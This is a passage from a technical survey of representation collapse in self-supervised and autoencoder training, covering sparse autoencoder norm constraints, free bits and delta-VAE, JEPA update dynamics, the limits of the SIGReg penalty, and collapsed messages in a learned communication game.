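Collapse to a constant encoder is optimal, even when λ is positive, unless some other setting of the parameters has a lower total loss. In the one-number model with a floor on the variance, the collapsed solution has a loss of μ and the useful one at w = 1 has a loss of 0.04, so the threshold is again μ = 0.04. The exploration strengths needed to keep majority voting from collapsing are similar thresholds.

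The proposition covers only exactly constant encoders. In the first table, the loss at μ = 0.001 is about 0.03% lower than at w = 0, and the solution's outputs have less than 1% of the intended spread. The comparison that matters in practice is between the collapsed solution and a usable one.

A second part of the proposition covers embeddings that vary in too few directions. If the floor penalty and the correlation penalty are both zero on a batch, the embeddings span all d dimensions. This requires more than d examples per batch, because the covariance matrix of B examples has rank at most B − 1. Lee's robot model used batches of 64 and 256-dimensional embeddings, so the two penalties could not both reach zero. The robot still completed 40% of 200 test episodes with two cameras, and none when Lee blacked out one of them. The embeddings evidently carried some information even though the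 guarantee did not apply.

### Fixing a length

A hard constraint needs no penalty weight, but it protects only the quantity it constrains. One example is the sparse autoencoder, which splits a language model's activations into many features, of which only a few should be active at once. The encoder computes how active each feature is, and the decoder multiplies each activity by a learned direction and adds up the results. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the activities.

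*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that training can lower this loss without making the features any sparser. Halving every activity and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged, and repeating this takes the penalty toward zero. The standard fix is to hold every decoder direction at length one.

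The activities still shrink. For a single feature of true size a, the best activity f minimises

(a − f)² + λf,

which gives f = a − λ/2, or zero if a is smaller than λ/2. In the paper's example, with a = 1 and λ = 1, the autoencoder reconstructs 1/2. With the same λ, a feature of size 0.4 would disappear altogether. Unit length closes one route to a small penalty and leaves this one open, much as a unit-length truth probe can still point in a direction where the data hardly vary.

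Fixing the length of one set of weights can also make a penalty act only on the others. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) penalizes the squared weights of both encoder and decoder. With unit-length decoder directions, the decoder's share of this penalty is constant, so the penalty shrinks only the encoder. In *Improved Training of Sparse Coding Variational Autoencoder via Weight Normalization* (2021), holding each filter at length one kept a few large filters from dominating the reconstruction and increased the number of active variables.

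### Minimum information in variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder turns each input into a probability distribution over codes, samples a code from it, and reconstructs the input from that code. Its loss is the reconstruction loss plus the KL divergence between this distribution and a fixed prior. If the divergence is zero for every input, every input has the same distribution over codes, so the code carries no information about the input.

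This collapse can be optimal when the decoder models the data well by itself. Suppose that using the code lowers the reconstruction loss by 1.5 but raises the divergence from 0 to 2. The total loss is then 0.5 higher than with an empty code. Free bits, a method from 2016, replaces the divergence in the loss with the larger of the divergence and a constant λ. With λ = 2, this term is 2 whether or not the code is used, so using the code lowers the total loss by 1.5. Free bits removes the incentive to lower the divergence below λ but does not push the divergence upward, so the code can stay empty if it does not improve the reconstruction.

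Delta-VAE, from 2019, restricts the distributions so that the divergence cannot fall below a chosen δ, whatever the parameters. In the simplest case, the prior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the encoder always outputs a Gaussian with variance 0.25 and an adjustable mean m. The divergence is

½(m² + 0.25 − 1 + log 4),

which is at least 0.32. However, it takes this value when m = 0 for every input, and the code is then independent of the input. The constraint guarantees a minimum divergence, which is not quite a minimum of information. What it does is make information cheaper. If the means themselves follow a Gaussian with variance 0.75, the average divergence rises to 0.69 and the code carries 0.69 nats, or one bit. The model pays 0.32 in any case, so the bit costs only 0.37 more.

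### Designs that change the updates

BYOL and SimSiam have no floor, so only the direction of their updates protects them from collapse. In *Drive vs. Decay*, De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026) worked out when this protection is enough for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict the embedding of a whole input from a partly hidden view of it. A target encoder produces the embedding to predict. Its weights are a moving average of the main encoder's, and a stop-gradient again keeps gradients from passing through it.

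With one number for each part, and all target features in use, the encoder weight w changes at the rate

dw/dt = −p²a w + p c w̄,

where p is the predictor's weight, w̄ the target encoder's weight, a the variance of the partly hidden view, and c its covariance with the whole input. The first term pulls w toward zero and the second drives it away. The drive wins near zero if

c/(pa) > 1.

When a = 1 and c = 0.8, setting p = 1 gives a ratio of 0.8 and the encoder collapses, but setting p = 0.5 gives a ratio of 1.6 and w grows. A slower moving average slows the growth but doesn't change whether w grows or the encoder collapses.

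In a larger linear model, each direction has its own ratio, and the number of directions with a ratio above 1 limits the rank the embeddings can reach. De Melo Costa and colleagues confirmed the boundary between collapse and learning in more than 800 configurations of a JEPA for tabular data. Their analysis describes behaviour near zero, so it predicts which models escape early in training but not how good their embeddings become afterwards.

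### A penalty on the whole distribution

In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) aimed to eliminate stop-gradients, moving averages and separate floors. They argue that embeddings should follow an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction, because this minimises the worst-case error when the later task is unknown. Their penalty, SIGReg, projects a batch of embeddings onto random directions, uses a statistical test to compare each set of projections with a standard Gaussian, and averages the mismatches. Only an isotropic Gaussian matches in every direction, so in theory the penalty rules out both constant and low-dimensional embeddings. A large model trained this way reached 79% on ImageNet.

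In practice the test uses only a finite batch. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) confined batches of 256 embeddings, each with 64 numbers, to 48 dimensions and adjusted them to minimise SIGReg. These batches scored better than any of 1,000 batches of Gaussian samples. With embeddings confined to 32 dimensions, the test still accepted 90% of the batches.

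The reason is sampling noise. Confining a Gaussian to r of d dimensions makes the variance of its projections differ from one direction to another, and the variance of those differences is

2(d − r) / (r(d + 2)).

For r = 48 and d = 64, this is 0.010. The noise in a variance estimated from 256 samples is nearly as large, at about 2/256, or 0.008. With 1,024 samples the noise falls to 0.002, and the test rejects the confined batches. Testing more directions does not help because neither number depends on how many are tested.

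The same collapse is easier to see in the angles between embeddings. For 256 true Gaussian samples in 64 dimensions, the squared cosine between two embeddings averages 0.0156, with a standard deviation of about 0.0001 for this average. For embeddings confined to 48 dimensions, the average is at least 0.0170, eleven standard deviations higher. Das and Chaudhari therefore match the distributions of both the embeddings' lengths and the angles between them. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, this gave 81.0% accuracy, compared with 78.9% for SIGReg. Adding a third penalty to make length and direction independent, as they are in a true Gaussian, brought the embeddings closer to the stated target but lowered accuracy to 80.0%. Some unevenness is therefore useful, and a departure from the Gaussian is not in itself a sign of collapse.

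*Hamiltonian JEPA* (Zoabi, Ali and Wolf, 2026) compares penalties on a standard deviation σ whose target is 1. The penalty (σ − 1)² keeps pushing σ away from zero because its slope approaches −2 as σ shrinks. The slopes of (σ² − 1)² and SIGReg, a smooth, bounded function of the embeddings, approach zero, so their push fades. In the paper's model, which learns from video to plan a robot's actions, replacing (σ − 1)² with SIGReg cut success at a block-pushing task from 93.3% to 36.7%.

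They limit this result to their own design, in which the penalty has to prevent collapse in many directions that the prediction loss does not train. They are right to do so because, as we saw with the floor on the variance, a penalty whose gradient fades near zero is enough when the gradient pulling toward zero fades equally fast and the penalty's weight is large enough.

### Partial collapse and misleading losses

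A model can lose most of its dimensions and still keep enough information to appear to work well. Das and Chaudhari found that the effective number of dimensions was far below the nominal number throughout LeJEPA training. *Contrastive latent representation learning with denoising score matching* (2026) also reports that LeJEPA embeddings were confined to a low-dimensional subspace.

Normalisation can hide a collapse. In one failed version of their model, Zoabi and colleagues normalised the numbers that the planner used, so each kept a variance of 1 even though the wider embedding they came from had collapsed to a single dimension. Measuring the spread after normalisation could not have revealed this.

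The training loss is also an unreliable guide. Balestriero and LeCun report that LeJEPA's loss closely tracked later accuracy on ImageNet, but with other data the loss can fall because the representations are collapsing. In *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, Dinh and Vo (2026) trained JEPAs on images and on text. A hidden patch of an image usually has few plausible contents, whereas a hidden word may have many. Suppose two words are equally likely in a gap and the encoder represents them as +1 and −1. The best single prediction is 0, with a squared error of 1. If the encoder represents both words as 0, the error drops to 0, but the encoder no longer distinguishes the words. Dinh and Vo found that, in all five samples of the data, the text embeddings became increasingly alike and worked poorly on other tasks, while the image embeddings did not collapse.

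A floor on the overall spread of embeddings is not a full solution, because features unrelated to the context can supply the spread. Dinh and Vo make this objection to SIGReg, which constrains the distribution of all embeddings together but not how they depend on the context. Lee notes the same limit for VICReg's floor. For example, embeddings can be well spread and still respond to the lighting instead of an object's position.

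Part of a model may collapse even when its encoder is good. Radha and Goktas (2026), in *UWM-JEPA*, trained a model to predict how a simulated system responds to actions. Under the usual training target, the part of the predictor that represents actions shrank to about 3% of the size of the rest. The target encoder's input already included the outcome of the action, so the predictor could match the target without using the action. When they instead used simulated outcomes of other, randomly chosen actions as targets, the action part grew to the same size as the rest.

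A recurrent network with the same number of parameters encoded past observations about as well, with a score of 0.894 against 0.901. But when trained on the new targets, it gave the same prediction for all 500 test examples of a task that required looking ahead, a failure that checking the encoder would not have revealed.

### Codes that stop carrying information

If spread is a poor measure of information, it may be better for the training objective to target information directly. In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, Capone (2026) tested this with a communication game. One network, the speaker, sees examples of a rule for transforming coloured grids and sends eight symbols from an alphabet of 32. A second network, the executor, sees only the symbols and a new grid, and must apply the rule. The speaker's reward is the executor's success.

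In the degenerate solution, the speaker sends the same message for every rule. The executor learns to ignore the message because it carries no information. Varying the message then earns no reward, so the problem sustains itself. When training included rules of every length from the start, the speaker fell into this state, and the executor solved only 2.3% of new three-step transformations. Starting with single-step rules and adding longer ones later raised this to 15.8%. With the original training order, adding a term that favours messages that depend on the examples raised it from 2.3% to 15.0%.

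A remedy that only increased the variety of messages worked badly. Rewarding only the grid cells that a rule changes raised the number of distinct messages for the 30 basic operations from 6 or 7 to between 13 and 16, but half of the operations still shared a single message, and success on new transformations was 1.9%. Across 50 runs, success had a rank correlation of 0.92 with how often the message identified the rule.

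Capone could not predict which sets of rules would lead to collapse. Training on everything at once collapsed to a single message with the original set of rules and most of its subsets, but not with one random subset of 17 operations. A separate set of 17 operations also never collapsed. Four candidate explanations failed: the number of operations, how easily the speaker confuses them, how much partial credit one operation earns when another is correct, and how much the message helps the executor.

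Adding the information term did no harm where there was no risk of collapse, so it could be used by default. There is still little evidence for doing so in language models. In a pilot with two copies of a half-billion-parameter model, the staged order that had worked for the small networks failed in all four runs. With the information term, seven of eight checkpoints had an informative code, and those seven solved 6% to 8% of new transformations, compared with 1.3% for a control.
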